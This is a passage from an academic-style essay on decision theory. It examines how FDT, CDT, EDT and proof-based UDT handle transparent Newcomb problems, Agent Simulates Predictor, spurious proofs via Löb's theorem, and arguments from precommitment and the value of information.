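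To save effort, a predictor might run a second simulation only if the agent's first answer failed to match the contents she was shown. The order then matters for the agent who one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty. Her first answer always matches, so the predictor stops after one simulation. She gets $1,000,000 if that simulation showed her a full box and $1,000 if it showed her an empty one. This predictor is searching for a prediction that would come true, as on the loose reading. No such prediction exists for the contrary agent, so the predictor still needs a default for her, whichever order it uses.

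### Straight and counterfactual predictors

In a 2026 post on pragmatic FDT, Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor knows what the agent will do, and nothing the agent can see before choosing depends on the prediction. The predictor in Newcomb's original problem is straight because box B is opaque. A counterfactual predictor knows what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Armstrong counts the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker as counterfactual.

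Armstrong claims that a counterfactual predictor turns a decision into a game. He compares it to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A proposer who expects the responder to reject a greedy offer makes a fairer one, so the responder benefits because she would have rejected an offer she never receives. According to Armstrong, one can always rewrite a counterfactual predictor as a player with its own goal. FDT's strange verdicts would then be familiar from games, where a good strategy can turn out badly in an unlucky case.

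The rewriting works for Drescher's rule. Suppose the predictor values a full box at 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if she two-boxes, and an empty box at 0.5 whatever she does. It will fill the box exactly when it expects her to one-box on seeing it full. Other payoffs produce the other two rules in the table. For example, the predictor will require one-boxing in both cases if it values an empty box and two-boxing at 3, a full box and one-boxing at 2, an empty box and one-boxing at 1, and a full box and two-boxing at 0.

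It does not work for every rule, however, if the predictor's payoffs depend only on what actually happens. Imagine a predictor that rewards people for ignoring the contents of the box. It fills box B for agents who always one-box and for agents who always two-box, and leaves it empty for everyone else. Its behaviour towards the four policies requires the following preferences:

- to fill the box for someone who always one-boxes, it must prefer "full, one-box" to "empty, one-box";
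- to leave it empty for the contrary agent, it must prefer "empty, one-box" to "full, two-box";
- to fill it for someone who always two-boxes, it must prefer "full, two-box" to "empty, two-box";
- to leave it empty for someone who one-boxes only if it is full, it must prefer "empty, two-box" to "full, one-box".

These preferences are circular, so no assignment of payoffs can produce them. One could let the predictor care directly about what the agent would have done in the other case, but then the rewriting is trivial, because any rule can be described as a preference for following it.

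Newcomb's original problem has no counterfactual predictor, but it can also be treated as a game in which the predictor is rewarded for matching the agent's choice and neither player sees the other's move. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, uses a predictor who is explicitly a player. Only the human player sees how a coin lands. She then makes a public choice between two options, and a demon earns a point for guessing how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted what she would do after heads and what she would do after tails. One of these predictions always concerns a case that does not arise, and Weatherson treats this as an ordinary prediction of a strategy. He has to stipulate what the demon does if her choice differs from its prediction, just as the transparent Newcomb problem needs a rule for agents whose answers differ.

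*How to formalize predictors* replaces the predictor with a sample of the agent's own decision, which turns both the opaque and the transparent problem into a single-player game. The player makes the same decision at two points without knowing which she is at, and her choice at one of them determines what is in the box. Whether a problem counts as a game therefore depends largely on how one formalizes it.

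People who agree to treat the transparent boxes as a game could still disagree about what to do. The standard method for games in which players take turns is backward induction, which starts from the last move. Once the box is full, the agent gains an extra $1,000 by two-boxing. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she gets $1,000, as she does under CDT. She does better only if she can commit to one-boxing before the predictor moves, or if she behaves as though she had. Armstrong accepts this and regards the dispute over FDT as an old one about whether to honour a commitment when doing so no longer benefits the agent. He doubts that the word "rational" can settle it.

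The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Nate Soares and an anonymous correspondent, addresses the same point. The correspondent suspected that game theorists would get these problems right once someone stated them precisely, and that FDT was a way of stating them. Soares replied that game theory's "best response" already contains an answer to the disputed question, because it evaluates each act as CDT does. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, standard game theory recommends defecting, whereas two players who know that they both follow FDT will cooperate. Armstrong's comparison does show that a good policy can lead to a bad outcome in a particular case without being incoherent, but not that the agent should stick to the policy when she finds herself in that case.

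### Situations the agent will never face

Drescher's rule depends on what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, but if the predictor is perfect, she will never see one. Chris Leong raises this difficulty in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. A perfect predictor, a full box and an agent who two-boxes in front of full boxes cannot coexist. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so it would be equally true that she one-boxes there and that she two-boxes there, and the predictor would seem to have no single correct prediction to make.

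An earlier post by Leong, *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, raises the same objection about Parfit's hitchhiker. If an agent resolves not to pay in a situation that cannot occur, it is unclear what she is committing to. All contradictory situations also seem to be equivalent, so she could not have different plans for different ones.

A commenter on the open-box post gave a simple reply. The predictor can build a simulation of the two-boxer, show it a simulated full box, and see what it does. If the agent is a computer program, the whole problem takes two steps:

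contents = full if agent(full) = one-box, otherwise empty

act = agent(contents)

The predictor runs the agent's program on the input "full" before anyone puts money in the box. For a two-boxer, the result is "two-box", so box B stays empty. The program then runs on the input "empty" and returns "two-box" again. Two-boxing therefore involves no contradiction, and the commenter wrote a short Haskell program to show this.

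Leong's own solution is similar. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, he separates the observations an agent receives from the world those observations describe. A fixed procedure converts each sequence of observations into a number, which the agent's decision algorithm takes as its input. The agent who never pays still has an output for the number that stands for "I am in the city", even though she is not in the city in any consistent world. Leong concludes that we can meaningfully ask what an agent would do given an impossible input, but not what she would do in an impossible situation. He later noticed that UDT already works in much the same way, because its policies specify actions for observations that the agent could never consistently make.

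This answer is satisfactory for the predictor. A calculator has a definite response to 6288 + 1048 even if nobody ever presses those keys, and we can work out that response without imagining that arithmetic is different. Likewise, what a two-boxer's program returns on the input "full" is an ordinary fact about the program. But the agent's own reasoning requires an account of counterpossibles, which FDT still lacks and which running the program doesn't provide.

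Soares makes a more ambitious reply in the exchange that MIRI published. He points out that any deterministic agent must reason about things that won't happen, since she considers several acts and will perform only one. Similarly, a predictor doesn't know which situations are contradictory until it has worked out what she would do in them. In the termite case, for example, the predictor imagines the agent receiving the letter when her house has no termites. If she would refuse to pay, an honest predictor cannot send her the letter in that case. Soares says that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that the situation never arises, but only because of what she would have done in it.

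In the discussion of his post, Leong accepted that the Haskell program might be correct, but said its author still had to justify it as a representation of the problem. The usual statement is that "you" see a full box, not that you or a simulation of you sees one. If we take those words literally and the predictor is perfect, the agent must one-box and has nothing to decide. We have to relax an assumption to get a real decision problem, and Leong thinks the choice of assumption is a matter of convention. The commenter replied that they did not disagree, since Leong was trying to justify an approach that people already used.

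When the agent is human, the conditional forecast has a definite answer only if the input specifies her beliefs as well as the contents of the box. A person who walks into the room sees the boxes and remembers what she knows about the predictor. If she is sure that it is perfect and that she always two-boxes, seeing a full box would mean that one of these beliefs is wrong, and what she does next may depend on which one she gives up. The predictor could avoid this problem by considering what she would do if she thought it slightly fallible, but *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* notes that an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor and a nearly perfect one differently.

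If the predictor runs a detailed simulation, the simulated agent may actually see the full box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that an agent in front of the boxes should then wonder whether she is the simulated one. If the predictor simulates both cases, two of the three agents who look at the boxes are simulated, which suggests a probability of two-thirds. The post argues that even a follower of CDT would then one-box. If she is in the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box, which is worth about $1,000,000 to the agent outside. If she is not, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worthwhile if her chance of being simulated is above about 0.1%, provided that she cares about the money the real agent gets.

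That argument depends on how the predictor works. In the open-box post, Leong denies that a predictor has to simulate everything that makes the agent who she is, since it may need only the parts of her mind that make the decision. If the predictor instead worked out her choice by general reasoning about her policy, it would not create anyone who sees a full box, and a CDT agent who knew this would take both boxes.

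## When the agent can compute the prediction

Conditional predictions solve the problem of an agent who sees the prediction by looking in the boxes. But an agent who knows how the predictor works and has enough computing power can also calculate the prediction, and so learn what is in box B even when it is opaque. Lewis and Richardson considered this possibility when they replied to Scriven that whether a secret prediction succeeds depends on who can finish calculating.

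### The diagonal step

An agent can run a predictor on her own code and do the opposite of what it forecasts, as the program in the halting proof does with a halting-checker. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls this the diagonal step and points out that it also works against more ordinary predictors. The agent only needs to know what the predictor does and have the resources to work out its conclusion. She then follows the contrary policy using a forecast she has calculated instead of one she has seen.

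The predictor can avoid a false forecast by predicting only what it can prove the agent will do. Its axioms must be sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. It then never finds a proof of what this agent will do, and falls back on whatever its designer specified for that case.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Computing power can also hurt an agent who isn't trying to defy the prediction. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, now called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which box B is opaque and the agent has so much more computing power than the predictor that she can simulate it completely. The predictor can't simulate her step by step, but it can reason about her in general terms, much as a weak chess player can be sure that a strong program will beat him without knowing what moves it will make.

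Suppose the agent computes the prediction before choosing. If she finds that box B is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 instead of nothing. She will therefore take both boxes either way, and the predictor can work this out without simulating her. It leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000. A weaker agent, unable to compute the prediction, could have reasoned that it would match her choice, one-boxed and received $1,000,000.

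This predictor would have made a different prediction about an agent with a different decision procedure, so it is not equivalent to a rock with "two-boxer" painted on it, to which two-boxing is the right response. Under FDT, the agent should let everything that depends on her output vary, including the prediction. But FDT doesn't specify how to do this once she has calculated the prediction and knows it as a fact of arithmetic.

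*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) discusses a game from Vladimir Slepnev that has the same moral. A human and a powerful agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply. It therefore gets $8 less than the human despite being the better predictor.

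### Searching for proofs

To study such cases exactly, one needs a version of the theory that a computer could in principle follow. Proof-based UDT is the best-known attempt. It replaces "suppose my function output this" with a statement that the agent can try to prove. Newcomb's problem becomes a short program, in which agent() returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
def world():
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
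    return box_b + 1000 if agent() == 2 else box_b
```

The program runs the agent's code twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Let A be the value of agent() and U the value of world(). The agent knows both programs, including her own, and looks for proofs of statements of the form

A = a → U = u

which can be read as "if I do a, I get u".

Soares and Fallenstein's version lists the possible outcomes from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. Starting with the best, the agent checks for each act whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the act leads to that outcome. She performs the first act that passes. In this program, neither act provably yields $1,001,000. One-boxing provably yields $1,000,000, as one can check by replacing both calls with 1, so she one-boxes. She doesn't have to locate the predictor's copy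 of her, because the proof covers every place where her code runs.

The procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program halts. Without one, an agent looking for a proof that doesn't exist might search forever. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm.

### Spurious proofs

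The arrow in these statements is the "if" of formal logic, which makes a statement true whenever its first half is false. So for an agent who two-boxes, "if I one-box, I get $0" and "if I one-box, I get a billion dollars" are both true. If she can prove that she won't one-box, she can also prove any statement of the form "if I one-box, then X".

Nesov shows how this could lead her to choose badly. Suppose she stops searching as soon as she has a payoff for each act, and the first proofs she finds are of A = 1 → U = 0 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. She two-boxes, since $1,000 is better than nothing. She misses out on $1,000,000 even though both statements are true. The first is true because she two-boxes, which makes A = 1 false.

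Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this a spurious proof in *Embedded Agency* and show that some agents are bound to find one. In their example, an agent can take a $5 or a $10 bill. She spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If she finds one, she takes the $5; otherwise, she takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if she takes the $5 she gets $5, and if she takes the $10 she gets $0".

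1. Suppose P has a proof. If she searches for long enough, she finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. She takes the $5 and gets $5, and the second half holds because she doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. Her axioms are strong enough to prove this, by the same reasoning.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any such system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.

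A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Her rule was biased because she took the $5 if she found a proof and the $10 otherwise. An agent who considers short proofs first and acts on whatever they imply will take the $10 here, because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that a spurious proof can also be short, and that its length barely increases as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough world the agent will find the spurious proof first.

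Being slightly unsure what she will do doesn't help the agent much. In another of their examples, an agent is confident that she almost always takes the left-hand path, and thinks she would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits. Going right then looks terrible to her, because damaged circuits would cause many other problems. If she always goes left for that reason, she has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

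Soares and Fallenstein's procedure can lead to the opposite error. An agent using it starts with the best outcome and will find that an impossible act leads to it. They imagine the procedure advising a program that always outputs "Low", for a payoff of 1, when "Med" would pay 2 and "High" would pay 3. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. The procedure may therefore recommend "Med".

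An agent who applies the procedure to herself avoids this problem. If the axioms proved that she would not perform some act, they would also prove that the act led to the best outcome. She would then perform it, making the axioms wrong, unless she had already found another act that provably achieved the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the conclusion that, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, she picks the best policy for which she can prove an outcome.

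### Doing whatever one proves one won't do

Nesov's remedy makes this protection explicit, so that it no longer depends on the order in which the agent considers outcomes. The agent applies the diagonal step to her own reasoning. Before comparing payoffs, she checks for each act whether her axioms prove that she won't perform it. If they do, she performs it immediately.

If her axioms are sound, she never has to do this. A proof that she won't one-box would lead her to one-box, making its conclusion false. Sound axioms don't prove falsehoods, so no such proof exists, and the same is true for every other act.

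As a result, there are no spurious payoffs. If the axioms proved both A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 1 → U = 0, they would also prove that A is not 1, because U can't have two values. They don't rule out either act, so each act has at most one provable payoff. Substituting 1 and 2 into the Newcomb program gives payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000. The agent can find no others, so she one-boxes.

The rule does not guarantee that she can prove a payoff for every act. It also makes her depend heavily on the soundness of her axioms. If they wrongly ruled out a disastrous act, she would perform it.

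Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar rule for agents who learn by experience. If such an agent is too sure of what she will do, she does something else. This teaches her what each act leads to, but only when she does it unpredictably. In their example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. She may still get the job if she would steal only as a random experiment, but not if stealing is her settled policy. A player in Newcomb's problem could be similarly misled. If the predictor can't foresee her experiments, she will two-box now and then, find $1,001,000, and wrongly conclude that two-boxing is better. Nesov's agent avoids this mistake because she never carries out the diagonal step, which is only a threat.

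### Why a bounded agent needs a limit

Without an oracle, the agent has to search through proofs one at a time. She will eventually find one that shows what she does, because the output of any halting program can be proved by running it and writing down every step. She can only hope to decide before she reaches such a proof.

Nesov therefore applies the diagonal step only to proofs up to some length L, which must be long enough to cover the two genuine proofs that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000. These proofs don't depend on how agent() works, so one can find L in advance. If the agent goes through proofs in order of length, she will have found both by length L.

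Suppose there were also a proof of A = 1 → U = 0 no longer than L. Combined with the genuine proof about one-boxing, it would yield a proof that she doesn't one-box, only a few steps longer than 2L. To find that proof, she needs to check proofs slightly longer than 2L for predictions of her own act, or slightly more than 2,000 symbols if L is 1,000. Finding it would trigger the diagonal step, which can't happen if her axioms are sound. So she won't find a proof of a spurious payoff before she decides.

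A commenter on the post noted that the limit is part of the agent's program, so raising it might lengthen the proofs it is supposed to cover. Nesov agreed that this could happen in some problems, though not in the Newcomb program. The method works only if there is some L that covers the necessary proofs when the agent's limit is set to L.

### Later work on Agent Simulates Predictor

The diagonal step prevents the agent from learning her own act too early, but in Agent Simulates Predictor she also has to avoid learning the predictor's act. Nesov suggested a patch for a predictor that tries to prove that she will one-box and otherwise assumes that she will two-box. The agent spends a small number of steps, M, looking for a proof that the predictor has forecast one-boxing, and two-boxes if she finds one. Since this predictor forecasts one-boxing only when it has proved that she will one-box,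 her search can't succeed within M steps if both sides' axioms are sound. She may still be able to prove that if she one-boxes, the predictor will have forecast it, which is all she needs to one-box.

Wei Dai objected that the agent could always prove the forecast by running the predictor, so the patch seemed to prevent the predictor from ever forecasting one-boxing. Nesov answered that M is tiny compared with what the agent is capable of, and that she decides before she has taken enough steps to simulate anything. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. Nesov had no complete answer, and listed proving that both sides one-box as an open problem.

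Slepnev formally modeled the problem, and *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives proofs for two versions of the model. One side reasons with Peano arithmetic (PA) and can search proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can only search proofs up to a fixed length. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. The predictor fills box B if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof that she two-boxes or finds no proof either way.

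| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search | ZFC, limited length | PA, any length |
| Predictor's search | PA, any length | ZFC, limited length |
| Agent's choice | One-box | Two-box |
| Box B | Full | Empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can't run the predictor's search to the end, but she can prove that the predictor's forecast will be right. She has a short proof in ZFC that she one-boxes if and only if PA proves that she does. It follows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and she finds no proof of a higher payoff.

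In the second, she can reproduce the predictor's whole calculation but can't prove that its axioms are sound. If the predictor had filled the box, she would prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and take both boxes. If it had left the box empty, she would prove that two-boxing yields $1,000 and again take both. The predictor can follow this reasoning in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

A commenter on that post suggested that two-boxing might be correct for an agent who doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would yield $0 without also proving that it would yield $1,000,000.

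Giving both sides more computing power would not help. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* uses modal UDT to develop an idea of Jessica Taylor's. In this version of UDT, the agent asks an oracle what is provable, so her proof search has no length limit. One side has a halting oracle, and the other has a stronger oracle that can answer questions about programs that use halting oracles. The results are the same. An agent with the stronger axioms and the weaker oracle one-boxes and finds the box full, while one with the weaker axioms and the stronger oracle two-boxes and finds it empty.

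### Agents who can tell that they are in a simulation

A predictor that does simulate the agent faces a different risk, because the agent may realize she could be the simulation. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argued that this possibility gives her a reason to one-box even under CDT. Bentham's Bulldog reports in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that many functional decision theorists have offered him this defence of one-boxing.

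FDT does not need the argument that the agent may be in a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that an agent who thinks she may be simulated supposes that her choice affects either the prediction or the money she takes, depending on which copy she is. An agent who follows FDT treats one output as settling both. The paper also shows that suitable beliefs about being simulated can reconcile CDT with the best policy in many problems, but not in some where the prediction jumps as the agent's probabilities change.

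Neal (2026) says in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor could predict someone almost perfectly only by simulating her thoughts, and that the simulated person's experience would be indistinguishable from the real person's. He concludes that CDT recommends one-boxing against such a predictor and two-boxing against one that relies on statistical patterns in data such as people's ages and school grades.

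Now suppose the agent can tell whether she is simulated or real, perhaps because the simulated room lacks some detail or her watch runs slowly there. She can then one-box when she is simulated and two-box when she is real. The predictor sees the simulated agent one-box and fills box B, so the real agent leaves with $1,001,000. FDT recommends this policy because "I am simulated" and "I am real" are different inputs to her decision function, and she can choose a different output for each.

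If her test is unreliable, let r be the probability that she takes herself to be real when she is, and s the probability that she takes herself to be real when she is simulated. If she two-boxes whenever she takes herself to be real, her expected payoff is

1,000,000(1 − s) + 1,000r

This exceeds the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing only if r is more than 1,000 times s. With a test that is right 99% of the time in both settings, she would expect $990,990, so she should ignore the test and one-box.

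A perfect simulation rules out any such test. A note on the Constructor Theory website points out that if either copy knew which one it was, the two would know different things, so the simulation would not be perfect. *FDT only applies to embedded agents* argues more generally that no agent who is part of the world can be certain that she is outside every simulation, but concedes that familiar simulations, such as dreams, are often imperfect enough to be detected. The predictor can also avoid the problem without simulating anyone, by working out what the agent's program returns on the input the real agent will receive.

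### Which limits on computing FDT needs

FDT's recommendation to one-box in front of an opaque box thus requires three conditions besides an accurate predictor. The predictor must be able to finish working out the agent's choice, by simulation or proof, from the same input she will have. The agent must be able to establish that the prediction depends on her choice. She must also settle on an act before she has proved what she will do or what the predictor has predicted, unless her theory tells her how to choose once she knows. She can meet this last condition by being too weak to find the proofs in time, or by stopping her search early even though she is strong enough to find them.

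A strong agent might not have to stop early if she treated a forecast she has calculated like one she can see. Her policy would then specify what to do if she calculates that box B is full, and the predictor could apply Drescher's rule to that case. She would one-box there for the same reason she would if she saw that the box was full. But she would have to evaluate the policy as if she did not know the result of the calculation, even though it follows from facts she already has. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical updatelessness and list it as an open problem. A UDT agent does what her earlier self would have committed her to do, but they point out that a realistic earlier self could not have foreseen every possibility.

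## Working out the answer for transparent boxes

Under Drescher's rule, there is one correct prediction about each agent, so we can calculate what each theory recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares do this for a predictor that is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do if it saw that box B was full.

### CDT and EDT

An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees a full box assigns probability 1 to the box being full. She compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, and takes both, however accurate the predictor is. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also implies that she should two-box.

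If box B is empty, she compares $1,000 with nothing and again takes both boxes. She therefore two-boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor leaves box B empty for her 99% of the time. Her prior expected utility is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception. A follower of EDT who is already certain that she will one-box cannot evaluate two-boxing, because she would have to condition on an event she gives probability zero. Their formula for EDT ignores such acts, so she one-boxes because no other act is left to consider. Schwarz doubts that EDT has this consequence. Many writers have argued that such conditional probabilities can be defined, and he sees no reason why she should choose an act with a defined value over one with an undefined value.

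### The FDT calculation

The graph for FDT has one variable for the agent's output on "full" and another for her output on "empty". The prediction matches her output on "full" 99% of the time, and the contents of box B determine which output controls her act. She sets the variable for what she sees, but keeps the probabilities she had before she looked.

She does this because her output on "full" matters even when she doesn't see a full box. The predictor forecasts that output, so her output helps determine whether the box is full. If she discarded the cases where the box is empty, she would ignore some consequences of the output she is choosing.

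Let q be the probability that she two-boxes on seeing an empty box. Whenever the box is empty, she expects $1,000q.

| Output on "full" | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box B full, $1,000,000 | Box B empty, $1,000q | $990,000 + $10q |
| Two-box | Box B empty, $1,000q | Box B full, $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

The paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00". One-boxing is ahead by $979,990 if q is 0 and by $979,010 if q is 1, so she can choose without knowing q. She can also work out q. Her output on "empty" doesn't affect the prediction and matters only when box B is empty, where two-boxing pays $1,000 more. So q is 1, and one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,010, against $11,000 for two-boxing.

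### How accurate the predictor must be

The same calculation works for any accuracy c. With q equal to 1, the two outputs are equally good when

1,000,000c + 1,000(1 − c) = 1,001,000(1 − c) + 1,000c

c = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000 ≈ 0.50025

FDT therefore recommends one-boxing if the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time. The threshold is slightly higher with an opaque box, at 50.05%, because an agent who one-boxes there gets nothing when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, whereas an agent who can see the empty box takes the $1,000.

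The threshold is so low because the agent gives up only $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000. In the comments on his review, Schwarz and a reader worked out a case with less favourable stakes. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She paid $20 only because she had worked out that Fred, following FDT, would return the $9. Otherwise she would have paid $10. Suppose she would not have asked for any of the $10 back. If she is right about Fred with probability c, returning the money is worth 11c + 10(1 − c) and keeping it is worth 10c + 20(1 − c). Fred should return it under FDT only if c is above 10/11, or about 91%.

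Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmail case where the predictor has to be even more accurate. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from a proportion e of those who would refuse, refusing costs an average of $1,000,000e and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses if e is below 0.1% and pays if it is above. The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent pays, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so the figure is presumably a misprint for 0.11%.

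### The formula and the arithmetic disagree

Just before their calculation for the transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares display the quantity that the agent is supposed to maximise. With the brackets tidied, it is

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a), OBS = full)

This is the expected payoff V when her output on "full" is a, given that she observes a full box. Conditioning on that observation leaves only cases where box B is full, in which one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The formula therefore recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

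Their arithmetic leaves this condition out. It includes the money she gets when box B is empty, which is where the terms in q come from, and it weights the outcomes by 99% and 1%. Their general definition of FDT, equation (4) in the paper, leaves it out too. For any observation x, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here x appears only in the name of the variable she sets. The corresponding formula for CDT does include OBS = x, and according to the paper's text, this is one of the two differences between the theories. The extra condition in the transparent case therefore looks like a slip, and the arithmetic represents the theory correctly.

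The official equation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* has no such condition either. Levinstein and Soares list observations among the inputs to the agent's algorithm, and their sum for the termite letter includes states in which no letter arrives. They mistakenly subtract $1,000 for a policy of paying in those states too, although the agent would have nothing to pay. This overstates the policy's cost, but refusing is still better after the correction.

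The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent chooses a whole policy, points the same way. She cannot condition on a full box while choosing a policy, because the policy also covers the empty one. With a 99% accurate predictor, the four policies have these prior expected utilities:

- one-box if box B is full and two-box if it is empty: $990,010;
- one-box whatever she sees: $990,000;
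- two-box whatever she sees: $11,000;
- two-box if box B is full and one-box if it is empty: $10,010.

The best policy still has her one-box when the box is full. The authors say that, as far as they can tell, choosing policies instead of acts matters only in some problems with several agents. It would also matter here if the predictor filled the box only for people who would one-box whether it was full or empty. An agent who chose one output at a time, and expected to two-box on an empty box, would then have no reason to one-box on a full one.

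FDT's recommendation thus depends entirely on not conditioning on what the agent sees. Demski describes a drawback of this in the essay *Coherent Care*. A follower of CDT or EDT can decide using only what she believes when she acts, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities she would have had before learning anything relevant. The prior is obvious in the transparent boxes problem, but in real life it is unclear what a prior should contain, for example which mathematical truths the agent should already know.

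### Should she do what she would have committed to?

The calculation shows what FDT recommends, but not why an agent who can see $1,001,000 should use probabilities from before she looked. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments, one of which is that followers of FDT end up richer. Another starts from the fact that followers of CDT and EDT would precommit to one-boxing on seeing a full box if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes. If it is rational to make a commitment, the argument goes, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had made it. Commitments take foresight and can cost money, and a follower of FDT doesn't need them.

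The premise about CDT is right if the agent can commit herself before the predictor makes its forecast. The commitment then raises her prior expected utility from $11,000 to $990,010, so she would pay up to $979,010 for it. Once the predictor has left, she would pay nothing, because the commitment could no longer affect the box's contents. A follower of EDT would still want to commit at that stage if she hadn't looked and the predictor could have foreseen the commitment, since committing would be evidence that the box was full.

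The weak point is the step from making a commitment to acting as though one had made it. Under CDT, committing early is worthwhile because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but leaving the $1,000 behind later causes nothing good. A causal decision theorist can therefore approve of the commitment and still say that an agent who never made it should take both boxes.

Comparisons of FDT with CDT in such cases often assume that an agent can decide in advance to follow FDT, which would itself bind her later behaviour. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, discussing a similar case, asked why a follower of CDT should not be allowed to bind herself in some other way. If both agents can bind themselves, both can get the $1,000,000.

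Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT recommends that an agent stop following CDT in future problems of this kind but keep following it in any that have already begun. They mention that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. The argument from precommitment has little force against someone who takes that view.

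A commenter on *Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory* tries to reconcile the theories by suggesting that they answer different questions. On this view, CDT identifies the rational decision in the agent's situation, and FDT identifies the rational policy across situations, so a rational policy can include irrational decisions. Demski rejects this reconciliation in *Coherent Care*, which regards an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose and argues that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. An agent who would pay $979,010 to prevent her later self from two-boxing is in conflict with that later self. This is a reason to want a theory that avoids such conflicts, but someone who thinks that learning new facts can change what an agent ought to do will not find the conflict surprising.

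### Would she rather not look?

The argument from the value of information starts from the economic principle that a fully rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. The usual reason is that she can ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of EDT would violate this principle by paying for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full.

With the blindfold on, she faces Newcomb's original problem, in which she one-boxes and expects $990,000. If she looks, she two-boxes and expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to see the boxes.

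This works only if the predictor takes the blindfold into account and forecasts what she would do while wearing it. Under Drescher's rule as stated, it forecasts what she would do if she saw a full box, which is to take both boxes. It would therefore probably leave the box empty whether or not she wore a blindfold, and if she knew this, she would gain nothing by wearing one.

It also gives no reason to reject CDT in this case. A follower of CDT takes both boxes with or without a blindfold, so she expects $11,000 either way and would not pay for the blindfold.

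A defender of EDT could add that the principle is less secure when someone else responds to how the agent will use the information. In a game, a player can be worse off for being well informed if the other players know she is. The information about box B hurts the follower of EDT because the predictor knows what she will do with it, not because it misleads her.

A follower of FDT gains from looking. If she wore the blindfold, she would one-box and expect $990,000. If she looks, she expects $990,010, because she can take the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that followers of FDT never expect information to harm them, because they already act as they would have committed to act. This claim is easier to defend for what an agent observes than for what she calculates, since in Agent Simulates Predictor an agent ends up $999,000 poorer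 by working out the forecast.

### Is it the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker?

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think the agent should pay the driver once the agent is safely in the city. They claim paying is "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing with transparent boxes.

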